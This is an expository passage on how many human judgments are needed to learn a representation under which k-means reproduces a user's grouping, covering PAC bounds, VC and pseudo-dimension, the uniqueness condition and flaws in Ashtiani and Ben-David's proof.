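# How many human judgments it takes to fit a learned representation to a user's notion of similarity

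## What the question asks and the learning theory it needs

Clustering means dividing items into groups so that similar items are together. Computers can do this quickly, but someone must first define "similar", and one collection can usually be grouped in several ways. Film reviews, for example, can be grouped by film or by whether the reviewer liked the film. Research on learning representations for clustering is about how a program can learn a particular person's notion of similarity, and how many examples that person must supply.

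Ashtiani and Ben-David (2015), in *Representation Learning for Clustering*, describe a customer service centre that wants to group its incoming requests. The file is too large to organise by hand, but the staff can sort a random sample of, say, a few hundred requests. A program then searches for a way of measuring similarity under which a standard clustering algorithm extends the staff's grouping to the whole file. Placing one request in a group counts as one judgment. Let n be the number of requests in the file, m the number of judgments and k the number of groups. The question is how large m has to be.

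### Representations, distances and k-means

A representation is a function f that turns each item into a list of numbers, so that the distance between two lists measures how dissimilar the items are. For example, f might record a request's length in tens of words and the number of times it mentions a payment. Four requests could then be (1, 0), (9, 0), (1, 4) and (9, 4). In straight-line distance, the two requests that never mention a payment are 8 apart, while the two 10-word requests are only 4 apart.

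The k-means method chooses k centres to minimise the average squared distance from each item to its nearest centre, then groups the items that share a nearest centre. For the four requests and k = 2, grouping by length puts the centres at (1, 2) and (9, 2), for an average of 4. Grouping by payment puts them at (5, 0) and (5, 4), for an average of 16. So k-means groups by length, even when the user wants the billing questions together.

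Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard in general. Practical programs instead start from random centres, assign each item to the nearest one, move each centre to the average of its group, and repeat until nothing changes. This procedure never raises the cost, but it can stop before reaching the minimum. If the centres start at (5, 0) and (5, 4), it stops immediately with the cost of 16. The theory below concerns the true minimum, not the result of this procedure.

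A linear map multiplies the list of features by a matrix, which re-weights and mixes them. The matrix with rows (1/4, 0) and (0, 1) divides length by four and leaves the payment count alone. The k-means objective is still 4 for grouping by length but falls to 1 for grouping by payment, so k-means switches to the grouping the staff wanted. A matrix with the single row (1/4, 1) also mixes the features, adding a quarter of the length to the payment count so that each request becomes one number. If d1 is the number of features before the map and d2 is the number after it, this second matrix has d1 = 2 and d2 = 1.

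Distance measured after applying a linear map W is called Mahalanobis distance. For two feature lists x and y, its square is (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y), where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. With the first matrix above, the squared distance is the squared difference in payment count plus a sixteenth of the squared difference in length. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning* (Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues, 2023) points out that Mahalanobis distances are only a subclass of the possible distances.

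The learner has to choose its representation from a class of functions fixed in advance, such as linear maps, and the number of judgments it needs depends on how rich that class is. Ashtiani and Ben-David show that for every grouping of the items, sensible or absurd, some representation makes k-means reproduce it exactly, such as one that maps each group to its own point. A learner free to use any function could therefore match the hand-sorted sample perfectly and still group the rest of the file arbitrarily.

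### Probably approximately correct

PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, is the standard way to make "enough judgments" precise. We assume for now that the groups have names, so a candidate f puts each request in either the right group or a wrong one. The true error T(f) is the share of the whole file that f gets wrong. The sample error S(f) is the share of the m sorted requests that f gets wrong. The learner can compute S(f) but not T(f).

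Let g be the candidate that the learner chooses and b the best one in the class. A learner succeeds in the PAC sense if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a number m(ε, δ) such that a random sample of at least that many judgments gives

Pr[ T(g) ≤ T(b) + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen candidate is at most ε worse than the best available. The difference T(g) − T(b) is the excess error. The sample complexity is the smallest m that guarantees this for every file and every way the user might want it grouped. We need δ because a random sample can always turn out very unrepresentative, and ε because even a typical sample misses fine detail.

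The guarantee is relative to b. If the best linear map misplaces 15 per cent of the requests (b = 0.15), then ε = 0.1 guarantees that the fitted map misplaces no more than 25 per cent. A richer class of maps can lower b, but finding a good map in it takes more judgments.

The number of judgments needed grows like 1/ε if T(b) is zero, meaning that some member of the class fits the user perfectly, and like 1/ε² otherwise. Alon and colleagues derive the same two rates for similarity judgments of the form "is the cat more like the rat or the plane?" For human judgments, it is safer to assume that no member fits perfectly, because people contradict themselves and their sense of similarity may not be a re-weighting of the recorded features.

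### A finite list of candidates

Take a single candidate f, fixed before anyone sorts anything. Its sample error is an average of m independent zeros and ones whose expected value is T(f). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays:

Pr[ |S(f) − T(f)| > ε ] ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

The inequality assumes independent draws, but it also holds when requests are sampled without replacement, as a service centre would sample them. The lecture notes *Some Statistical Learning Theory* give one-sided bounds on the gap, at 95 per cent confidence, of 0.39 with 10 examples, 0.12 with 100 and 0.04 with 1,000.

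A hundred sorted requests would be enough if g were fixed in advance, but the learner picked g because it looked good on this very sample. Sutherland (2025) explains in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* that the choice of g depends on all the examples together, so its errors on them are no longer independent and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. The sample error can then be far too low. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses at random, the probability that at least one of them gets all ten right is about 62 per cent. A learner that picked this person as the best forecaster would report a sample error of zero for someone who is wrong half the time.

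The remedy is to control all the candidates at once. Suppose there are N of them. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the chance that any candidate's sample error is off by more than ε is at most 2N exp(−2mε²). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

With that many judgments, and probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's sample error lies within ε of its true error. This property is uniform convergence, and once it holds it no longer matters how the learner arrived at g. Let g be the candidate with the lowest sample error. Then

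T(g) ≤ S(g) + ε ≤ S(b) + ε ≤ T(b) + 2ε.

The first step applies uniform convergence to g, and the last applies it to b. The middle step holds because g has the lowest sample error of any candidate, including b. The true error of g is therefore at most 2ε higher than that of b.

With N = 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2,120 judgments for an excess error of at most 0.1, which corresponds to ε = 0.05. A thousand times as many candidates raises this only to 3,501, because the number of judgments grows with the logarithm of N. The size of the file, n, does not appear in the formula, for the same reason that an opinion poll of a large country need not be larger than one of a small country. With 300 sorted requests, about what the service centre had in mind, the excess error is guaranteed to be at most 27 percentage points. Sutherland reduces 2,120 to 1,981 by noticing that b and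 the other candidates each need checking in only one direction.

Fewer judgments are needed if some candidate fits perfectly, because one mistake is enough to eliminate a candidate. A candidate whose true error exceeds ε gets through m sorted requests without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than exp(−εm). There are at most N such candidates, so m ≥ ln(N/δ)/ε is enough to eliminate them all with probability at least 1 − δ. For the same 1,000 candidates and a permitted error of 0.1, that is 100 judgments, compared with 2,120 in the general case. Reducing the permitted error to 0.05 takes 199 judgments with a perfect candidate and 8,478 in the general case. The general case takes more because the learner has to tell an error rate of 15 per cent from one of 25 per cent, and random fluctuation in an error rate shrinks only as 1/√m.

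### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

There are infinitely many linear maps, because their entries are real numbers. But a computer stores every number in a fixed number of bits, so N can be treated as finite. Sutherland tries this on a 100-megabyte neural network. Even for a very loose target, an excess error of 20 per cent with even odds of success, the formula gives about 28 billion examples. The union bound is wasteful here because it adds a separate failure probability for each network, even when two networks differ by only 0.00001 in one parameter and have almost the same errors.

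A much simpler class shows how loose a bound based on ln N can be. Each candidate is a threshold t on a line, with requests longer than t in one group and the rest in the other. There are infinitely many thresholds, so ln N is infinite. Suppose, though, that some threshold fits the user perfectly, and the learner picks any t that separates the two groups in the sample. Consider two bands, one just below the right threshold and one just above it, each holding a share ε of the requests. The learner's error can exceed ε only if the sample misses one of these bands entirely. Each miss has probability at most exp(−εm), so ln(2/δ)/ε judgments are enough. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 37 judgments.

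The relevant quantity is therefore the number of ways the class can label a given set of items. A class shatters a set of items if it can assign two labels to them in every possible way. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

Thresholds shatter any single point, since t can be set below it or above it. They cannot shatter two, because no threshold places the shorter request in the "long" group and the longer one in the "short" group, so their VC dimension is 1. Suppose instead that each candidate is an interval that labels everything inside it 1 and everything outside it 0. Intervals shatter two points, since one can cover both, either or neither. They cannot shatter three, because an interval that covers the outer two also covers the middle one, which makes the labelling 1, 0, 1 impossible, so their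 VC dimension is 2.

The definition also applies when the things to label are comparisons. Alon and colleagues place a cat, a rat, a plane and a train on a line and ask which of two items is nearer to a third. Asking "plane or train?" about the cat and again about the rat gives a shattered set of two questions, because each animal can go next to either vehicle. Three questions about the cat alone (rat or plane, plane or train, rat or train) are not shattered, because the rat can't be nearer to the cat than the plane is if the plane is nearer than the train and the train is nearer than the rat.

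If a class shatters 2m items and the user labels m of them, those labels carry no information about the other m. So for any learner, some target in the class leads to an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

Once the number of items exceeds the VC dimension, a class can produce only some of the possible labellings, and that share shrinks quickly as items are added. On ten distinct points, thresholds produce 11 of the 1,024 possible labellings and intervals produce 56. In general, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)^d labellings of m items when m is larger than d + 1, with e ≈ 2.718. This bound grows as a power of m, while the number of possible labellings, 2^m, grows exponentially. The proof of uniform convergence compares the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so only the labellings of 2m items matter, and their number replaces N. The logarithm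 of that number grows roughly like d ln m.

A sharper version of the argument gives a sample complexity of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² when no member of the class fits perfectly. No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If a member does fit perfectly, (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε is enough, up to a constant. The constants omitted from these formulas can be large, so substituting a value for d does not yet give a usable number of judgments.

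The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, as it does for thresholds and intervals, but not always. The class of functions that test whether sin(θx) is positive has one parameter, θ, but an infinite VC dimension, because a suitably fast wave can pick out any subset of a well-chosen set of points, however large the set.

### Outputs with more than two values

The VC dimension covers only labellings with two labels. A representation outputs real numbers, and a user may sort items into a dozen groups, so the theory of learned representations also uses two related measures.

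The pseudo-dimension applies to classes of real-valued functions. It is the size of the largest set of items that can be given fixed thresholds, one per item, so that functions in the class produce every pattern of values above and below them. Weighted sums w1x1 + w2x2 of two features can produce every pattern for the items (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose values are w1 and w2, but cannot do so for any three items. More generally, Ashtiani and Ben-David use the standard fact that weighted sums of d1 features have pseudo-dimension d1.

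The Natarajan dimension extends the VC dimension to more than two labels, and equals it when there are only two. Requiring the class to produce every possible labelling would be too strict, so the definition lets us choose two different labels for each item and requires the class to produce every combination of those. Suppose a line is cut at two places into zones called low, middle and high. Two items can take every combination if the left one's options are low and middle and the right one's are middle and high. A third item further right would have to be high whenever the second is high, which leaves it without a second option, so the dimension is 2. With k labels the sample complexity has the same form as before, except that the upper bound gains a factor of about ln k.

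## Learning a representation from a user's grouping of a random sample

Researchers gave clustering programs hints about what the user wants well before Ashtiani and Ben-David. Ailon and Begleiter, in *Active Learning of Custering with Side Information Using ε-Smooth Relative Regret Approximations*, trace the idea to two independent papers from 1999. Demiriz and colleagues used group labels for single items, while Ben-Dor and colleagues used two kinds of statements about pairs. A must-link constraint puts two items in the same group, and a cannot-link constraint keeps them apart.

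### Must-link and cannot-link constraints

Wagstaff, Cardie and colleagues (2001), in *Constrained K-means Clustering with Background Knowledge*, built such constraints into k-means. As *Value, Cost, and Sharing* explains, their algorithm changes only the assignment step. It assigns each item to the nearest centre it can join without breaking a constraint, and stops without an answer if there is none. This can fail even when a valid grouping exists. Suppose k = 2 and the user wants request B apart from both A and C. If the algorithm has already put A and C in different groups, B can't join either one, although putting A and C together would have left the other group for B.

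Later methods penalized each broken constraint instead of forbidding violations. *An algorithm for clustering with confidence-based must-link and cannot-link constraints* (2022) accepts both strict constraints and ones that can be broken for a penalty.

None of these methods change the distance itself, which Ailon and Begleiter compare to "adding crutches to a lame distance function". If the distance groups requests by length, a must-link constraint between two billing questions brings those two together but has little effect on the thousands of requests that have no constraints.

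In *Distance Metric Learning with Application to Clustering with Side-Information*, Xing, Jordan and colleagues (2002) present an algorithm that learns a distance from examples of similar pairs and, if the user supplies them, dissimilar pairs. Any standard clustering algorithm can then use this distance. Without such a method, they write, a user who dislikes the output of k-means may have to adjust the distance by hand until the groups look right.

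Ashtiani and Ben-David object that methods of this kind choose the distance by a criterion with no clear connection to k-means. A distance can separate every pair correctly and still lead k-means to the wrong grouping. Suppose a learned distance places ten requests at 0 on a line, ten at 4 and one at 10, and the user wants the first twenty together and the last one alone. Requests from the same group are then at most 4 apart, and requests from different groups are at least 6 apart. But k-means with k = 2 splits the large group and puts the last request with the ten at 4, because this reduces the total squared distance to the cluster means from 80 to about 33.

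In 2004, Bilenko and colleagues tried to optimise the distance and the grouping together. Ashtiani (2018), in *A PAC-Theory of Clustering with Advice*, argues that their objective lacks a justification and that their algorithm may not find a good solution. Ashtiani also notes that almost nobody in this field had worked out how many hints a user must give. The exception was a model by Balcan and Blum in which the user looks at a complete grouping and tells the program to merge two groups or split one. But the user must then look over the whole data set in every round, and the service centre wanted a program because its file is too large for that.

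### The protocol

At the 2014 Schloss Dagstuhl seminar *Analysis of Algorithms Beyond the Worst Case*, Avrim Blum suggested the more direct approach of keeping k-means fixed and searching for a distance under which it reproduces the user's groups. Ashtiani and Ben-David turned this into a four-step protocol.

1. Draw m items at random from the data set X, which has n items.
2. Have the user sort them into groups.
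3. Pick a representation f from a class F that the designer fixed in advance.
4. Run k-means on the whole of X under f.

The user judges only m items, but the learner sees all n and uses the unsorted ones in both step 3 and step 4. Learning theorists call this setting transductive, meaning that the learner already has the items it will have to group. If new requests keep arriving, Ashtiani and Ben-David say their analysis still applies, provided that the learner also gets a large sample of unsorted requests. This condition is mild because unsorted requests require no effort from the user.

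The number of groups, k, is also fixed in advance, and the sample may not contain all of them. If one group makes up 1 per cent of the file, a random sample of 100 requests misses it about 37 per cent of the time. Ashtiani leaves learning the right k to future research.

### Comparing two groupings

The account of PAC learning above assumed that groups have names. In practice the staff make piles, k-means produces numbered groups, and we don't know in advance which pile corresponds to which number. The solution is to try every way of matching the piles with the numbered groups and keep the one with the fewest mismatches. For two groupings C and D, Ashtiani and Ben-David define the difference as

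Δ(C, D) = min over σ of (1/n) Σᵢ |Cᵢ △ D_σ(i)|.

Here σ matches each group Cᵢ with a group D_σ(i) of D, and Cᵢ △ D_σ(i) is the set of items in exactly one of the two groups.

This formula counts every misplaced item twice. If the user puts a request in group 1 and k-means puts it in group 2, the request adds one to the first term of the sum because it is missing from the k-means group 1, and one to the second term because it is missing from the user's group 2. Balcan, Blum and Gupta (2013), in *Clustering under Approximation Stability*, avoid this by counting only the items of Cᵢ that are missing from D_σ(i). Ashtiani keeps the doubled formula in the thesis but changes an ε in one theorem to 2ε, as the double counting requires.

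We use "error" for the share of misplaced items, which is half of Δ, so an excess of 0.1 in Δ means 5 more misplaced items per hundred. This factor of two changes the constants in a sample complexity but not how fast it grows.

Another option is to count the pairs of items on which two groupings disagree. Balcan and colleagues point out that this count is not very informative when there are many groups of similar size, because most pairs are in different groups under any grouping. With k such groups, any two groupings disagree on at most about 2/k of the pairs. For twelve groups that limit is about 17 per cent, even if the groupings are unrelated. Two random groupings into twelve groups are about 92 per cent apart when measured by the share of misplaced items.

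### The best-fit learner and its guarantee

Let C* be the user's grouping of the whole file, most of which the user never states, and let C^f be the grouping that k-means produces on the whole file under f. Ashtiani and Ben-David analyse a learner they call TERM, for "transductive empirical risk minimizer". It computes C^f for every f in F, compares each C^f with C* on the m sorted items only, and chooses the f with the fewest mismatches. They use TERM to prove how many judgments are enough, not as a practical program, since even one exact k-means solution is hard to compute.

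Their definition of success is the PAC guarantee with groupings in place of labels. A learner has sample complexity m(ε, δ) if, for every data set X and every grouping C*, a random sample of at least m(ε, δ) items gives

Pr[ Δ(C^g, C*) ≤ inf Δ(C^f, C*) + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here g is the representation the learner chooses, and the infimum (inf) is the lowest difference that representations in F can reach or approach. C* can be any grouping, so F need not be able to express the user's notion of similarity, but the guarantee is only relative to the best f in F.

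The problem would be easier if the right representation were already known. *Semi-Supervised Algorithms for Approximately Optimal and Accurate Clustering* (2018) assumes that the user's groups are an optimal k-means solution under a known representation, so the learner only has to find the boundaries between them. With r features, the number of judgments grows like k²r/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The growth is 1/ε rather than 1/ε² because some candidate clustering matches the user's groups perfectly.

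### An example with eight buttons

Suppose a user wants to divide eight buttons into two piles. We record colour on a scale from 0 (red) to 1 (blue), and size as 0 (small) or 1 (large). The last column shows where the user would put each button.

| Button | Colour | Size | User's pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | A |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | B |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | B |
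| 7 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | B |

The user is sorting by colour and thinks of the purple button, number 4, as a kind of red. The class F contains two weightings: (1, 0), which uses only colour, and (0, 1), which uses only size.

Under the colour weighting, the purple button is the only one whose group isn't obvious. K-means puts it with the blue buttons because that gives an average squared distance of 0.016, compared with 0.034 if it goes with the red ones. Under the size weighting, k-means separates the small buttons from the large ones, with an average squared distance of zero.

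Suppose the random sample is buttons 1, 2, 5 and 7, and the user puts 1 and 2 in one pile and 5 and 7 in the other. The colour weighting reproduces this grouping exactly. The size weighting puts 1 with 5 and 2 with 7, which misplaces two of the four buttons however we match the groups. The learner therefore picks colour, which misplaces only button 4 among the other four buttons. Its sample error is zero and its true error is 1/8, so Δ is 1/4 by the doubled formula. No choice in F would have been better, because the size weighting misplaces four of the eight buttons.

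A different sample could have led the learner to the worse weighting. There are 70 ways to draw four buttons from eight. Colour fits better in 52 of them, and the two weightings tie in 17. Size fits better only in the sample of buttons 1, 4, 7 and 8, where both buttons from pile A are small and both from pile B are large. If the learner tosses a coin to break ties, it chooses the size weighting about 14 per cent of the time. For this user and these buttons, the learner therefore finds the better weighting from four judgments with δ of about 0.14.

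The example also shows why TERM runs k-means on the whole data set before using the sample. If the sample is buttons 4, 5, 6 and 7, clustering only those four with the colour weighting would separate the purple button from the three blue ones, as the user does. But the same weighting puts purple with blue when all eight buttons are clustered, an error that a learner would miss if it clustered only the sample.

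### Why the class has to be restricted

Suppose F contained every possible function instead of two weightings. As we saw earlier, k-means could then reproduce any grouping. To prove this, take any division of the file into k groups, even a random one, and let f map every item in group i to the number i. All n items now sit on k points, so placing one centre on each point gives a k-means cost of zero. Any other division into k groups must put items from two of these points in the same group. One centre cannot be at distance zero from both points, so the cost of that division is positive. Therefore k-means under f returns the original division.

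This argument by Ashtiani and Ben-David holds even with a single output feature, so limiting the number of outputs would not help. Requiring k-means to have a unique solution would not help either, because the solution here is already unique.

When F contains a perfect fit for every way of grouping the unsorted items, the sorted sample gives no information about them. If the user's grouping of those items is random, the learner will place only one in k of them correctly on average, where k is the number of groups. With 300 of 10,000 requests sorted into ten groups, it would misplace about 87 per cent of all the requests, even though the best function in F misplaces none.

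Linear maps are more constrained. If one request's features are the average of two others', every linear map places it halfway between them. When k-means puts the two outer requests in the same group, the middle one must join them, so judgments about some requests limit how others can be grouped. This limit disappears if no request's feature list is a linear combination of the others', which requires at least as many features as requests. A linear map can then collapse each group to a single point too, whatever the grouping.

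### The uniqueness condition

K-means can have more than one best grouping, although we have assumed so far that it has only one. In our earlier example, the four requests were (1, 0), (9, 0), (1, 4) and (9, 4), where the first feature is length and the second is the number of mentions of a payment. If a linear map f halves the length, the requests form a square, and grouping them by length gives the same k-means objective as grouping them by mentions of a payment. Both groupings are then optimal, so C^f and the error of f are undefined.

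Near-ties are also a problem. K-means groups by length if we multiply length by 0.51, but by payment if we multiply it by 0.49. The proof of the sample bound needs similar maps to give similar groupings, but these two almost identical maps disagree about half the items. In *Stability of K-Means Clustering*, Rakhlin and Caponnetto found a related problem when the data change instead of the map. K-means is stable even on completely new data from the same source if there is a single best solution, but if there are several, replacing around √n of the n items can make it unstable.

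Ashtiani and Ben-David therefore require every map f in F to be (η, ε)-unique, meaning that any grouping whose cost is less than η above the minimum must differ from the best grouping by less than ε. The designer can start with any class and remove the maps that don't meet this condition.

The condition usually rules out some linear maps. As we reduce the weight on length from 1 to 1/4, k-means switches from one grouping of the four requests to the other, so the two groupings must tie at some weight in between. For η = 1 and a small ε, the condition rules out every weight between about 0.43 and 0.56.

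The condition may discard the best map. Under the colour weighting, moving the purple button to the red group raises the cost by only 0.018 but changes the grouping by 0.25, as measured by Δ, so the colour weighting fails the condition with η = 0.02 and ε = 0.1. The size weighting passes because the cost of its second-best grouping is 0.1 higher than that of its best. The size weighting is then the only candidate left, and a learner that chooses it satisfies the guarantee with no excess error, even though it misplaces half the buttons.

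Ashtiani and Ben-David accept this consequence, and state on their conference poster that the learner should be compared only with maps that have unique solutions. They argue that nobody can interpret the output of a map that corresponds to several different groupings. This argument is persuasive for exact ties, but less so for the colour weighting, which has a single best grouping and fails because of one borderline button.

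The condition also depends on the units. Doubling the colour weight multiplies every k-means cost by four, which widens the gap from 0.018 to 0.071. The colour weighting then meets the condition, although k-means groups the buttons exactly as before. Ashtiani and Ben-David's proof restricts the outputs of f to between 0 and 1, which rules out this doubling but still allows a map to be scaled down. Dividing the size weight by three would make that weighting fail the condition too.

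The original version of the condition, by Balcan and colleagues, avoids this problem by using a ratio. It requires every grouping whose cost is at most c times the minimum to be close to the user's. Rescaling multiplies all costs by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. For the colour weighting, the second-lowest cost is about 2.1 times the lowest.

Checking for uniqueness takes no judgments from the user, because uniqueness depends only on the items and the map. Meilă's *How to tell when a clustering is (approximately) correct using convex relaxations* gives a method that can sometimes certify, for a particular data set, that a k-means grouping is close to optimal and that any other good grouping is similar to it. Meilă (2019) sees no reason to think that data sets with such a clear best grouping are typical, but argues that they are the ones worth clustering. Ashtiani and Ben-David's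 condition is stricter because it has to hold under every map that remains in F.

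## From the richness of a class of representations to a sample size

With a finite list of N candidate maps, the number of judgments grows with ln N. The main theorem of Ashtiani and Ben-David extends this to infinite classes. They show that a finite list of maps can produce almost every grouping that the whole class F can produce, and that the length of this list depends on a capacity measure called Pdim(F). The resulting sample complexity is of order

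(k + Pdim(F) + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Their proof contains some small slips and one real gap. The bound survives, but for a different learner from the one they analyse.

### Groupings as yes/no functions

A sample is ε-representative if, for every f in F, the difference Δ between C^f and the user's grouping C* is within ε of the same difference computed on the sample. By the same steps as for a finite list, if the sample is ε/2-representative, then TERM, the best-fit learner, chooses a map whose Δ is at most ε above the lowest in F. The remaining question is how large a random sample must be to be representative.

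Δ is awkward to work with because it contains a minimum over all ways of matching the groups. Ashtiani and Ben-David therefore fix a matching and define a function h that equals 1 on the misplaced items and 0 on the others. The average of h over the file is the share of items misplaced under that matching.

In the example with eight buttons, one matching of the colour weighting's groups with the user's piles misplaces only button 4, and the other misplaces the remaining seven. Their average errors are 1/8 and 7/8 over all the buttons, and 0 and 1 on the sample of buttons 1, 2, 5 and 7. If every such average is within ε of its value on the sample, then the smallest average over all the buttons is within ε of the smallest on the sample, because changing each number in a set by at most ε changes the minimum by at most ε.

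With k groups there are k! matchings, so each map gives k! functions. Let H be the class of these functions over all maps f in F. The functions take only two values, so H has a VC dimension, but it is hard to find directly because each h in H depends on its map f through a k-means solution that involves all n items.

A small capacity for F also doesn't guarantee a small capacity for H, since capacity can grow when functions feed into one another. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) gives an example of a class with pseudo-dimension at most 2 for which feeding the output of one member into another produces a class with infinite pseudo-dimension.

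### Similar maps give similar groupings

Ashtiani and Ben-David instead compare maps with each other. Let r be the average distance between f(x) and f′(x) over all items x in the file. We want to show that C^f and C^f′ are nearly the same when r is small. The near-ties described earlier can make this fail, so the proof relies on the uniqueness condition.

Assume that each map has d2 outputs, all between 0 and 1. For any centre μ, replacing f(x) with f′(x) changes the squared distance to μ by

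‖f(x) − μ‖² − ‖f′(x) − μ‖² = (f(x) − f′(x)) · (f(x) + f′(x) − 2μ).

All the numbers in the last bracket are bounded, so its length is at most some constant c. Replacing f with f′ therefore changes the k-means cost of any fixed set of centres by at most cr.

Now let M and M′ be the best sets of centres under f and f′. Consider a hybrid grouping P, which assigns each item to the centre in M′ that is nearest to f(x). Its cost under f is at most

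cost(f, M′) ≤ cost(f′, M′) + cr ≤ cost(f′, M) + cr ≤ cost(f, M) + 2cr.

The middle step holds because M′ is the best choice for f′, and the other two steps swap one map for the other. So under f, P's objective value is at most 2cr above that of the best grouping. If 2cr is less than η, the uniqueness condition for f implies that P differs from C^f by less than ε.

A similar calculation shows that P is also within 2cr of the lowest cost under f′, so it differs from C^f′ by less than ε. Therefore Δ(C^f, C^f′) is less than 2ε. Lemma 1 of the paper states this for r below η/12.

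### Replacing the class with a finite list

An r-cover of F is a list of maps from F such that every map in F is within average distance r of one on the list. The covering number N(r) is the length of the shortest such list.

For example, suppose each item has one feature x between 0 and 1, and F contains the maps f(x) = wx for every w between 0 and 1. F is infinite, but the five maps with w = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 form a 0.1-cover, because every map in F is within 0.1 of one of them at every x. A similar grid over p weights has 5^p points, so the logarithm of its size is proportional to p.

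By Lemma 1, each map in F gives nearly the same grouping as some map in an η/12-cover. Each function in H therefore agrees, on all but a small share of the file, with one of about k! × N(η/12) functions. This leads to the paper's Theorem 3, a sample size for uniform convergence of order

(ln k! + ln N(η/α) + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

where α is a constant. The matchings add little. Twelve groups can be matched in 479 million ways, but the logarithm of that number is only 20. Since ln k! is at most k ln k, this term becomes the k in the final bound.

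To get from a small cover to uniform convergence, Ashtiani and Ben-David cite a theorem from a textbook, Anthony and Bartlett's *Neural Network Learning* (2009). For functions with values between 0 and 1, it limits the probability that any sample average is off by more than ε to

4N exp(−mε²/32),

where N is the size of a cover at scale ε/16. The exponent is 64 times smaller than in Hoeffding's inequality, so the constants are much worse. For the earlier list of 1,000 candidates, which needed 2,120 judgments, this formula gives about 144,500.

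### Pseudo-dimension with several outputs

Covering numbers depend on the scale r, so it is convenient to bound them using a single number for the class. According to Anthony and Bartlett, a class of functions with one output between 0 and 1 and pseudo-dimension q has an r-cover of size at most

e(q + 1)(2e/r)^q.

For q = 5 and r = 0.1, this is about 8 billion, and its natural logarithm is about 23. The size of the file does not appear in the formula.

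A representation usually has several outputs. Let F₁ be the class of functions that the maps in F can use for their first output, F₂ the class for their second, and so on. Ashtiani and Ben-David define

Pdim(F) = d2 × max Pdim(Fᵢ).

If a map has three outputs whose classes have pseudo-dimensions 2, 5 and 5, then Pdim(F) is 15. The definition can overstate the richness of F. If the three outputs are always copies of one function from a class of pseudo-dimension 5, Pdim(F) is still 15, even though the learner chooses only one function.

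We can cover F at scale r by covering each output's class at scale r/d2 and combining these covers in every possible way. This works because the distance between two output vectors is at most the sum of the gaps between their entries. The size of the combined cover is the product of the individual sizes, so the logarithms add and ln N(r) is roughly Pdim(F) × ln(2e·d2/r). Substituting this into Theorem 3 gives a uniform convergence bound in terms of Pdim(F) (Theorem 4). Combining that bound with the opening step about representative samples gives the sample complexity stated at the start (Theorem 5).

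### What the logarithms contain

Ashtiani and Ben-David say their notation hides logarithmic factors of k and 1/η. It must also hide a logarithm of d2, because the scale r/d2 shrinks as the number of outputs grows.

Factors like these are sometimes a by-product of the proof. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026) describe in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* how mathematicians used chaining to remove a factor of ln(1/ε) from the bound for yes/no functions. Chaining uses a series of finer and finer covers instead of a single one.

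But no refinement of the proof can remove ln(1/η) in general, as the following class shows. Take k = 2, and let divisions 1 to M be all the ways of dividing the file into two groups. Let the map f_j send every item in the first group of division j to j/(M + 1) and every item in the second to (j + ½)/(M + 1). K-means under f_j returns division j, so learning fails here just as it does when F contains every function.

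Yet the pseudo-dimension of this class is only 1. Every output of f_j is lower than every output of every later map. Therefore, if one map is above the threshold at item x and below the threshold at item y, no other map can do the reverse, so the class cannot produce all four patterns on two items.

The bound holds for this class only because η has to be tiny. M is roughly 2^(n−1), so the two groups under each map are about 2^(−n) apart, and ln(1/η) is larger than n. With the logarithm included, the formula gives a number of judgments larger than the number of items in the file.

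### Errors that affect only constants and logarithms

Because of the double counting in Δ, the averages of h have to be twice as accurate as the paper assumes. This multiplies the required number of judgments by four.

The definition of H also needs a small change. In the paper, each h compares the groupings of two maps in F, but the user's grouping need not come from any map in F. We fix this by always comparing C^f with C*. This also corrects the count of functions, since covering pairs of maps would take up to N² pairs, while covering the single map f takes only N maps.

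Another error is that the paper sets the constant c in Lemma 1 to 3. Each entry of f(x) + f′(x) − 2μ can range from −2 to 2, so the vector's length can approach 2√d2, which is about 2.8 for two outputs but 3.5 for three. With the correct constant, the argument above needs r to be less than η/(4√d2). The published threshold of η/12 still works for up to nine outputs because the paper's calculation had some slack, but a representation with 100 outputs needs η/40. Since r appears only inside a logarithm, this correction adds another multiple of ln d2 to the sample size.

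A map built by combining covers for the separate outputs may not belong to F or satisfy the uniqueness condition. Replacing each such map with a nearby member of F, where there is one, solves this and at most doubles r.

The scale of the uniqueness condition matters more. The textbook theorem requires a cover of H at scale ε/16, but (η, ε)-uniqueness gives one only at a scale of about ε. With all the factors included, an excess of ε in Δ requires uniqueness at a scale of about ε/64. For ε = 0.1 and a file of 10,000 requests, every near-optimal grouping would have to agree with the best one on all but seven requests.

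This stricter condition removes more maps from F unless the designer also lowers η. For example, the colour weighting for the buttons meets the condition for every ε once η is below 0.018, the gap between its best and second-best groupings. Lowering η increases the sample size only logarithmically. In a large file, however, moving one item changes the average cost by at most d2/n. If the condition does not allow even one item to move, η can be no larger than d2/n, and the term with Pdim(F) grows by a factor of about ln n.

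### Close on average, far apart on the sample

The serious problem is that Ashtiani and Ben-David apply Anthony and Bartlett's theorem with a cover measured over the whole file, and Ashtiani repeats this step in the thesis. The theorem uses the largest covering number for any set of 2m items because its proof, like the VC argument, adds an imaginary second sample of m items. The proof then replaces each function with a member of a cover that is close to it on all 2m items. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026) has a similar result that also uses covers on samples.

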